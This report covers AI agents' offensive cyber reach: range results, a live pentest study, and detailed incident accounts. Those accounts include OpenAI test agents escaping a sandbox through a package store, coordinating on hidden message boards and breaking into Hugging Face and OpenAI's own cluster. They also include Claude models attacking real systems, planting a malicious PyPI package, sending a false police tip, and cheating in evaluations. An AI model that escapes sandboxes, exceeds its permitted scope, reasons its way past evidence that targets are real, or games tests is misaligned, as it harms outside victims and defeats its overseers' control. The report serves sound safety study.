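AISI hasn't yet published results on this range for other companies' models, so the comparison covers only one developer. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, also found that a newer model did better on its FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved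 on the easy, medium and hard challenges and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, though, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

A model that succeeded in every completed run on a hardened network still fails against many individual products. One likely reason is that a network gives an intruder many components to attack, and a weakness in one of them, or in how two of them fit together, may be enough. A challenge with a single product offers fewer options. The number of things a company's agent can contact may therefore matter more than how secure any one of them is.

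Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, soon catch up with the strongest closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models, which only their developers can run. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between March and June 2027.

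### An ordinary account on AISI's own platform

A company that deploys an agent usually gives it a working account, not just a network connection. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the closest published test of that situation, which AISI ran on the cloud platform its own staff use for research. The platform keeps each researcher's data separate. AISI tested several models on a staging copy, used for trying out changes, which held no real data but had the same defences as the original.

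The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access on a developer's machine. Their task was to get higher privileges, read other researchers' data or obtain credentials, and nobody had planted anything for them to find.

One model found a five-step path that let an ordinary user take over other users' work and read their data, without those users doing anything. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The real platform also had the weakness, and AISI fixed it.

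The platform's rules did not permit a researcher to read a colleague's data. But while the flaw existed, any researcher account could reach that data, and so could any agent working under one. The data had been protected because no user had both the skill and the patience to put the five steps together. That protection disappeared once an agent could do so for the price of a hotel room, although nobody had changed any permissions.

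The exercise compares models less exactly than the ranges do, because AISI doesn't publish a score for each model. AISI reports that all the models it used found something worth fixing, and that the most capable ones combined several flaws to move between systems and reach data they weren't authorised to see. This is consistent with the idea that weaker models can find individual links in a path while stronger ones can complete it, but it can't show how large the difference is.

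A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected traffic from the staging platform.

The models also reported many problems that turned out to be minor, mostly when they only read the source code. That method produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer judged many of these to be less serious than the model suggested or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and for others the platform already had protection elsewhere that the model hadn't checked. AISI doesn't say how many, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. Checking the reports took so much of the engineers' time that this method, though the easiest to start, required the most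 human effort.

Vulnerability counts are an unreliable measure of reach, because a list of 50 supposed flaws doesn't show that an agent can use them. The five-step path is better evidence, because the agent followed it to data it had no permission to read.

### Tests and attacks on live networks

The main baseline for comparing agents with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025). With a large university's consent, ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents tested its live network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets.

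The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of the reports it submitted were correct. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. However, agents raised more false alarms than people did and struggled with tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface.

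ARTEMIS is the software around a language model. It divides the work among several agents, writes their instructions and checks their findings. The existing agents in the study, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. A company that upgrades this software can therefore extend an agent's reach without changing its model or permissions.

The study scored the vulnerabilities that each participant reported, so it doesn't show how deep into the network any of them could have gone. It is also a year old, and its agents ran on models that came well before Mythos Preview. The result is better read as a measure of what agents could already do by the end of 2025 than as an estimate of what they can do now.

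A test in October 2026 went further into a real organisation, but the tester and the target disagree about what it showed. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that it exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

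Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral should have carried it out, but they agree that the agents got in. The agents had no permission to use the business systems, and they reached them through an outside supplier's software, a route that a company's own map of permissions can easily leave out. But nobody ran a weaker model from the same starting point, so the case can't show how much of the success came from the agents' capability and how much from a weakness that many intruders could have exploited.

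Criminal attacks raise the same difficulty. In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). People had broken into organisations in several sectors using agent software designed for authorised testing. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't otherwise have had. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

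Attackers often use cheap open models, and they succeed by trying familiar weaknesses in more places for longer. This fits the results for token budgets better than those for Zero Energy. On a badly maintained network, a moderately capable agent may already reach nearly everything the best one could, in which case a stronger model makes little difference.

### No defenders, and orders to attack

AISI's range tests can be criticized for making things easy for the attacker. The two older ranges have no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said it couldn't tell from these ranges whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

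Zero Energy only partly answers this objection. Its network was hardened and its machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to an attack in progress. The test on AISI's cloud platform used real alarms, and one set detected the agent, but AISI doesn't describe a security team trying to shut it out. The objection doesn't apply to the criminal intrusions that the NCSC reported, because the victims had whatever defences they normally have. It also doesn't apply to Cathedral's test, in the sense that Anthropic's systems were live. But neither the intrusions nor Cathedral's test compares models, and the tests that do compare them had no active defenders.

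The times on Zero Energy suggest that defenders would not erase the differences between models unless they responded quickly enough to stop all of them. Suppose that an alarm sounds when an attack begins and the security team needs 24 hours to investigate and cut off the intruder. The team would stop a typical GPT-6 Astra run, which takes 42.6 hours, but would be too late for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, which takes 15.4. The two models have the same reach without defenders, but the faster one has much more against this team. A team that responded within an hour would stop both.

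Staying unnoticed matters as well as speed, but the ranges don't penalise alarms, so they can't show whether a more capable agent would be better at it. Researchers have started to build ranges that could test this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits an attacking agent against a defending one. The attacker gets the address of its entry point but no map of the network or credentials for it. Running different models as the attacker against the same defender would answer the question much more directly.

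The other half of the objection is that researchers told the models to attack. This is the right way to measure reach, because an agent not asked to attack may leave much of its reach unused.

AISI tested the models on Zero Energy without the protections that OpenAI adds to limit help with hacking. The scores therefore show how well the permissions alone would contain the models if those protections failed or someone removed them, not what a member of the public could get GPT-6.2 Astra to do. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can try to remove its protections.

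Because the agents were ordered to attack, these scores measure their ability and don't show whether they would attack without being told to. They don't show, for example, that an office agent with a dull task would start looking for a way into the finance system. AISI has seen some unprompted behaviour of this kind. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task, and had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

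## How did OpenAI's test agents reach Hugging Face's servers?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of a sandbox with no internet access and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to attack test programs, not Hugging Face. The agents left messages for each other in a store of software packages and made the store send requests to the internet for them. They then found publicly leaked credentials of Hugging Face users and exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe such activity the company has found from its models.

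The networks were live rather than part of a cyber range, and Hugging Face had not agreed to a test. The incident is unusually well documented because both companies published timelines and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

### What OpenAI had granted

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only that vulnerability.

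The permissions were narrow too. An agent could run commands in its own sandbox, work on its target and install packages. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the sandbox as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages.

The packages came from a store that OpenAI hosted using a commercial product called Artifactory. The store was allowed to contact the internet to download packages from public collections. The agents had no permission to use the internet, but they were all allowed to use the store. Until early July, many of the sandboxes also shared one credential for it.

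METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the research model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that it trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things.

### Warning signs in May and June

Agents had been using the store in unintended ways for months. OpenAI's records show an agent writing a file to it as early as April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run needed documents from the internet and tried to make the store fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent was missing a file for its task and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. By the next day, more agents had found such notes and started writing their own. These notes formed the first message board, which the agents could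 create without exploiting a flaw.

On May 26, agents succeeded in relaying requests through the store to the internet by exploiting a flaw, relying partly on information from the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated experiment with limited web access found six publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July intrusion, but agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts six weeks before it.

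A month later, on June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw in how the store renewed credentials and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts for themselves and within days were running their own programs on the store.

An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a way into other systems, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

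On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. Responders then found the unauthorised administrator account. OpenAI took the store offline, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and rebuilt the store from scratch, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or its significance. They treated the incident as a break-in to one service, and the tests resumed on July 7.

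In attack-graph terms, OpenAI had removed one edge but had not searched again for remaining paths. The rebuilt store could still contact the internet, and agents could still leave things in it.

### From the package store to the open internet

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, within a day of the tests resuming, an agent loaded a public web page through the store. The agents had found another flaw in it, a zero-day. Later that day they had a message board again. They no longer had the shared credential, but the new store let them create folders without logging in, and they could write messages in the folder names.

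On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, as OpenAI had configured them to do. The agent then reached the internet through the store.

Relaying single requests through the store was awkward, so the agents looked for a better method. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running a related hacking benchmark in an application that anyone on the internet could contact without logging in. An agent exploited the application and took full control of the container it ran in. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents could now reach other systems from an ordinary computer on the open internet.

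The agents also used credentials already exposed in public to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service, according to an update to OpenAI's first statement. They used one account as a relay and staging post and another for storage, and only read data from the other two.

### Into Hugging Face

The agents suspected that Hugging Face might host material related to their tests. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Each credential belonged to a user with permission to upload material. For the rest of that day, agents also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI has seen no sign that any succeeded.

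When a user uploads a dataset, programs called workers open it on Hugging Face's production servers. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return its own secrets, including credentials for the production system. The worker acted as a confused deputy, using its own access to reveal secrets that the user whose account the agent had borrowed couldn't read. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent exploited a different flaw to run a command on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

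The agents now had each worker's permissions. They used them to gain full control of one of the underlying machines and to read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers run as one system. Around midnight, they used that credential to get administrator-level access to a cluster. OpenAI describes this access as read-only, but within hours agents had started their own programs in two other connected clusters, and one of those programs had control over the machine it ran on. The expansion from a single worker took less than 13 hours.

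Agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network and used them to connect their launchpad as if it were an employee's computer. They downloaded four private collections of source code. On July 13, one agent changed some of that code and submitted the change as a draft, but nobody merged it into the product. Hugging Face shut the agents out the same day. They had been inside its network for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

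| Stage | Date | What the agents used |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving messages in the package store | From May 12, and again from July 8 | A permission they held |
| Relaying requests through the store to the internet | From May 26, and again from July 8 | A flaw |
| Gaining administrator rights on the store | June 26, and again on July 13 | A flaw, combined in June with the shared credential |
| Taking over the outside launchpad | July 9 | A flaw in a Modal customer's application |
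| Acting as Hugging Face users | July 10 | Credentials found in public |
| Reading a worker's secrets | July 11 | Those users' permission to upload, and a flaw |
| Running code on 41 workers | From July 11 | The same permission, and another flaw |
| Administrator-level access to a cluster | Night of July 11–12 | Credentials taken from a worker |
| Downloading private source code | July 12–13 | Credentials taken from Hugging Face's systems |

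The agents didn't need administrator rights on the store to reach Hugging Face. They lost those rights when OpenAI rebuilt the store, failed to regain them on July 9, and got them back on July 13, two days after they got into Hugging Face. The fix in early July closed a real security hole, but the agents reached Hugging Face by another route.

The agents exploited flaws to get out of OpenAI's sandbox, into the launchpad and onto the workers. They did much of the rest by logging in, so the later stages took less ingenuity than the earlier ones.

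To get from the sandbox to a worker, the agents used at least two flaws unknown to the software's makers, one in the package store and one in Hugging Face's dataset processing. If no easier route existed, the workers had a k of at least two on the k-zero day measure. The agents still found the flaws they needed within about four days of the tests resuming.

### A shared service as an indirect path

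OpenAI's main conclusion about its network was that denying the sandboxes direct internet access was not enough, because agents inside them could still reach and exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that might provide a route to the internet.

Each network permission was reasonable. Agents could contact the store, and the store could contact the internet. An agent could reach the internet only through requests that the store's software forwarded, so OpenAI had in effect made a package manager part of its security boundary.

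Bug-free software in the store would have stopped the relaying but not necessarily the messages between agents. METR's understanding is that the product isn't explicitly designed to keep users from seeing each other's activity. Agents could see which packages others had requested before any of them had tried to communicate, and this is how some realised that other agents were there.

A shared service can also let an agent affect other people's programs. On July 9, agents exploited another flaw in the store to replace a trusted program with their own. Any sandbox that then requested the trusted program could have received the substitute. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that anything ran the substitute. The agents could therefore briefly reach other sandboxes in OpenAI's research environment, although no agent had permission to touch another's sandbox.

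### How messages pooled the agents' reach

The main message board began late on July 8, when an agent stuck on its task asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

When an agent posts a credential, anyone who reads the post can use the permissions that come with it. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials posted them on the board, giving every reader potential access to Hugging Face. On July 11, the first production credentials appeared on the board 26 minutes after a worker had disclosed them, and agents in separate tests used them. Agents also shared techniques through the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90%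 quickly joined in.

Pooling successes matters most when each step is hard. Suppose a path has five steps and any one agent has a 2% chance of managing each. An agent working alone completes the path about three times in a billion. If 100 such agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes it is about one in three million. But if they share every success, a step is solved for all of them as soon as one agent solves it. Each step then has an 87% chance of being solved, and the whole path has a chance of about 49%.

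These figures are illustrative and make the agents look more capable than they are, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places. Real cooperation was also messier, with agents ignoring requests to pause, overwriting each other's work and, at least once, accidentally impersonating each other. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was distraction.

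Sharing also weakened limits that OpenAI had set for each agent. An agent's run ended when it used up its token budget, but its notes stayed on the board. The agent that started the main board passed its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then directed hundreds of others. A cap on one agent's tokens is a poor guide to what the group can do if the next agent can start where the last one stopped.

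Less successful agents gained access through other agents' discoveries. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a Hugging Face credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another reproduced the method for running code on a worker, but was denied access when it tried to read the cluster's secrets with that worker's credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardened range, where it had no other agents' discoveries to build on. A test of one model working alone can therefore underestimate what it can reach when stronger agents' results are available to it.

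### The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster

The agents also broke further into OpenAI. This didn't contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, but it shows how access can outlast the agents that first gained it.

On July 13, agents exploited another flaw in the package store and stole the key it uses to sign credentials, so they could make administrator credentials for themselves. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found an encrypted copy of the key in a part of the store that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there, along with what was needed to decrypt and use it. The agents that found the key used it to become administrators.

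The same day, in another run, agents found a publicly known flaw in the operating system of the machine hosting the store. They adapted a published attack, took control of the machine and moved through the connected network. Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's intrusion detection tool, and opened public entry points that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

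That detection tool had raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, before the agents took control of the machine, and OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own, and wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI warned Hugging Face that it had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which made OpenAI realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, twelve days had passed since the agents got back onto the internet.

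### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI ran these tests without several protections that its products have, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. It left them out to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's monitors of the models' written reasoning weren't running either.

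After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These change what agents choose to do, but they don't repair the store or revoke a leaked credential. A hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and a single agent found the credentials that let the others in. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though testing this was outside its remit.

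Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers had the same kind of safeguard, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### What the evidence can support

Hugging Face wrote that disclosure before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its fuller timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Most of the timeline's detail comes from logs the agents left on their launchpad. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with the hacking tests, and that no other customers' models or datasets were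 affected. The agents could have read or changed much more than they did, so the damage doesn't show how much they could reach.

The timeline refers throughout to a single "agent", but METR found hundreds. To Hugging Face, many agents working through one launchpad would have looked much like one intruder. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the tests' solutions, while METR thinks most agents were more interested in clues about how the tests were scored.

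METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI set the period they examined, which ended on July 13 and so excluded the cluster takeover. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. METR didn't check OpenAI's technical report, and it relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in.

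The three also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. The message counts come mostly from simple searches of the board and should be fairly reliable, but the number of attackers and the descriptions of their motives depend more on the model's judgement.

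The incident does not prove that a more capable model reaches further. According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face's team noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the main difference was speed. The research model did most of the damage, but it ran in about 95% of the agents, so it would probably have done so even if GPT-5.6 Sol had been just as capable.

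## When do agents use access that nobody meant them to have?

In the cases published so far, AI agents have mostly exceeded their scope when they couldn't find an intended way to finish a task. They did so more often when they had longer to work, and training that rewarded workarounds probably contributed. More capable models don't seem to exceed their scope more often. Anthropic gave eight of its models coding tasks in a sandbox that they couldn't finish without leaving it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out of the sandbox in 70% of runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, almost never did.

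### Ability and inclination

Cyber ranges measure an agent's ability to go beyond its permissions. Its inclination is how often it goes outside its scope when nobody has told it to.

The chance that an agent exceeds its scope in a run is the chance that it tries times the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a weak model tries in 40% of runs and succeeds in 5% of its attempts, while a strong model tries in 4% of runs and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. Both exceed their scope in 2% of runs, so an administrator who only counts incidents can't tell them apart. But if an unusually frustrating task made both models try every time, the weak one would succeed in 5% of runs and the strong one in 50%.

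To measure how inclined a model is to use access that nobody meant it to have, researchers have to leave such access open and see whether the model uses it. Several companies did this by accident in 2026.

### Four incidents behind an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). None of the organisations it managed to contact had noticed the intrusions.

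In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic says it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The three incidents in the first review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate isn't a useful estimate of how inclined models are to use unintended access, because a model that solves its task in the intended way has no reason to look for another.

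All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the evaluation company Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a separate incident in July, AISI had deliberately given a model internet access.

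Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online. Once there, it entered outside systems without permission. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the company found that Claude had used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Many weaker models could probably have done the same, so these cases are better evidence of Claude's inclinations than of its abilities.

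| Model | State of its task | What it got into | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | A stranger's machine, with administrator rights | Briefly considered the possibility and carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the string on its target | A real company's live service | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
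| Claude Mythos 5 | It was looking for a way into its target | A security company's database | Decided that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Its target had shut down after 24 hours | A real company's application | Eventually stopped |

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target, which belonged to a fictional company, before it looked for anything else the company owned. It found a real company with almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read their chats and deleted an account. Its written reasoning described the website and its users as real. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

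Mythos 5 got onto the real internet at its 30th of nearly 1,900 actions. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection that most Python software comes from, for the fictional company to install. It first needed an account, which took more than a thousand actions to get, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that this was not the real PyPI, partly because the systems it contacted gave the year as 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to enter that company's database.

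The research model was more careful. When its target disappeared, it tested whether the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a company's application. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit the task, but the command for ending it didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. After it first failed to quit, it looked for other machines and found a stranger's that it could access. It used a password from a file on that machine to gain administrator rights, then read somebody's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its tokens.

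### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). It had told the models they were in a simulation, and they kept describing real systems as simulated in their written reasoning, so their mistake seemed arguably reasonable. Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped, which was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but it warned against concluding much from three cases.

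By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed two tendencies. One, which it called biased reasoning, is to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other, recklessness, is to keep trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

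In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

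Telling the model plainly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers soon after it had committed to the plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. It was twice as likely to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that the operators wouldn't read the answer, but even then it did so only 27% of the time.

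Opus 4.7 already thought its target was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. It also claimed in 75% of answers that it was authorised to attack. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision, which had looked reassuring in July, may have been luck. That possibility removes most of the support for the idea that the newest model was the best behaved.

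The evidence against the July explanation is strongest for Mythos 5, because Anthropic changed what the model saw and compared how it behaved. Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs of doubt it hadn't written down, but found only weak hints. AI graders classified most of the replies, and staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

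The two explanations are compatible because the misconfiguration gave the models access, and their tendencies affected whether they used it. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the network had been closed as intended.

### How newer models behaved in a replication

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation. In one, the model gets a capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going outside the exercise's stated scope. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another simulation, the model gets ordinary programming work that it can't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

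| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5's rate is about two and a half times that of Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models do no better in that exercise than the oldest models in the table, but they are much less likely to try to leave a sandbox during programming work. A model's inclination to use unintended access in one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its inclination in another.

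Anthropic gives several reasons why the rates may differ in real use. Another AI model runs the exercise and tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushes the rates up. Nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits.

The most serious doubt is whether the simulation shows how the models would behave on real systems. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written, correctly, that its situation was fake in some way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might behave better on the real internet if they recognised it as real, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. The replication can't settle this because it contains no real systems.

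Anthropic is also unsure how precisely these tests rank its models. The gap in the hacking exercise between Mythos 5 and the other models in the table is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 31% and 33% isn't.

### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's review also covered tests that deliberately gave Claude internet access so it could do realistic tasks on live websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from these tests and from the company's own use of Claude. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around token or fee requirements for data, used link shorteners to avoid limits on a web-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form.

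*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and the data to a state agency, which charges for access. Anthropic hasn't published how many cases it found or how many runs it checked, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It came across a police department page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it might have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

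Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, and sending the tip took no hacking skill because anyone could use the form. The police's system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the list presumably didn't anticipate a murder inquiry. A person with the same instructions would almost certainly have understood that sending a false tip was forbidden, so a list of forbidden actions only works if the agent also understands its purpose.

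Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. Even so, it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Rule-breaking and capability

AISI looked for the same behaviour in models from different companies. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. AISI's hacking exercises allow a model to attack only particular targets in particular ways. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, or probing the test software for the answer.

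Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between these two rates is unlikely to be chance, given the 475 runs per model reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

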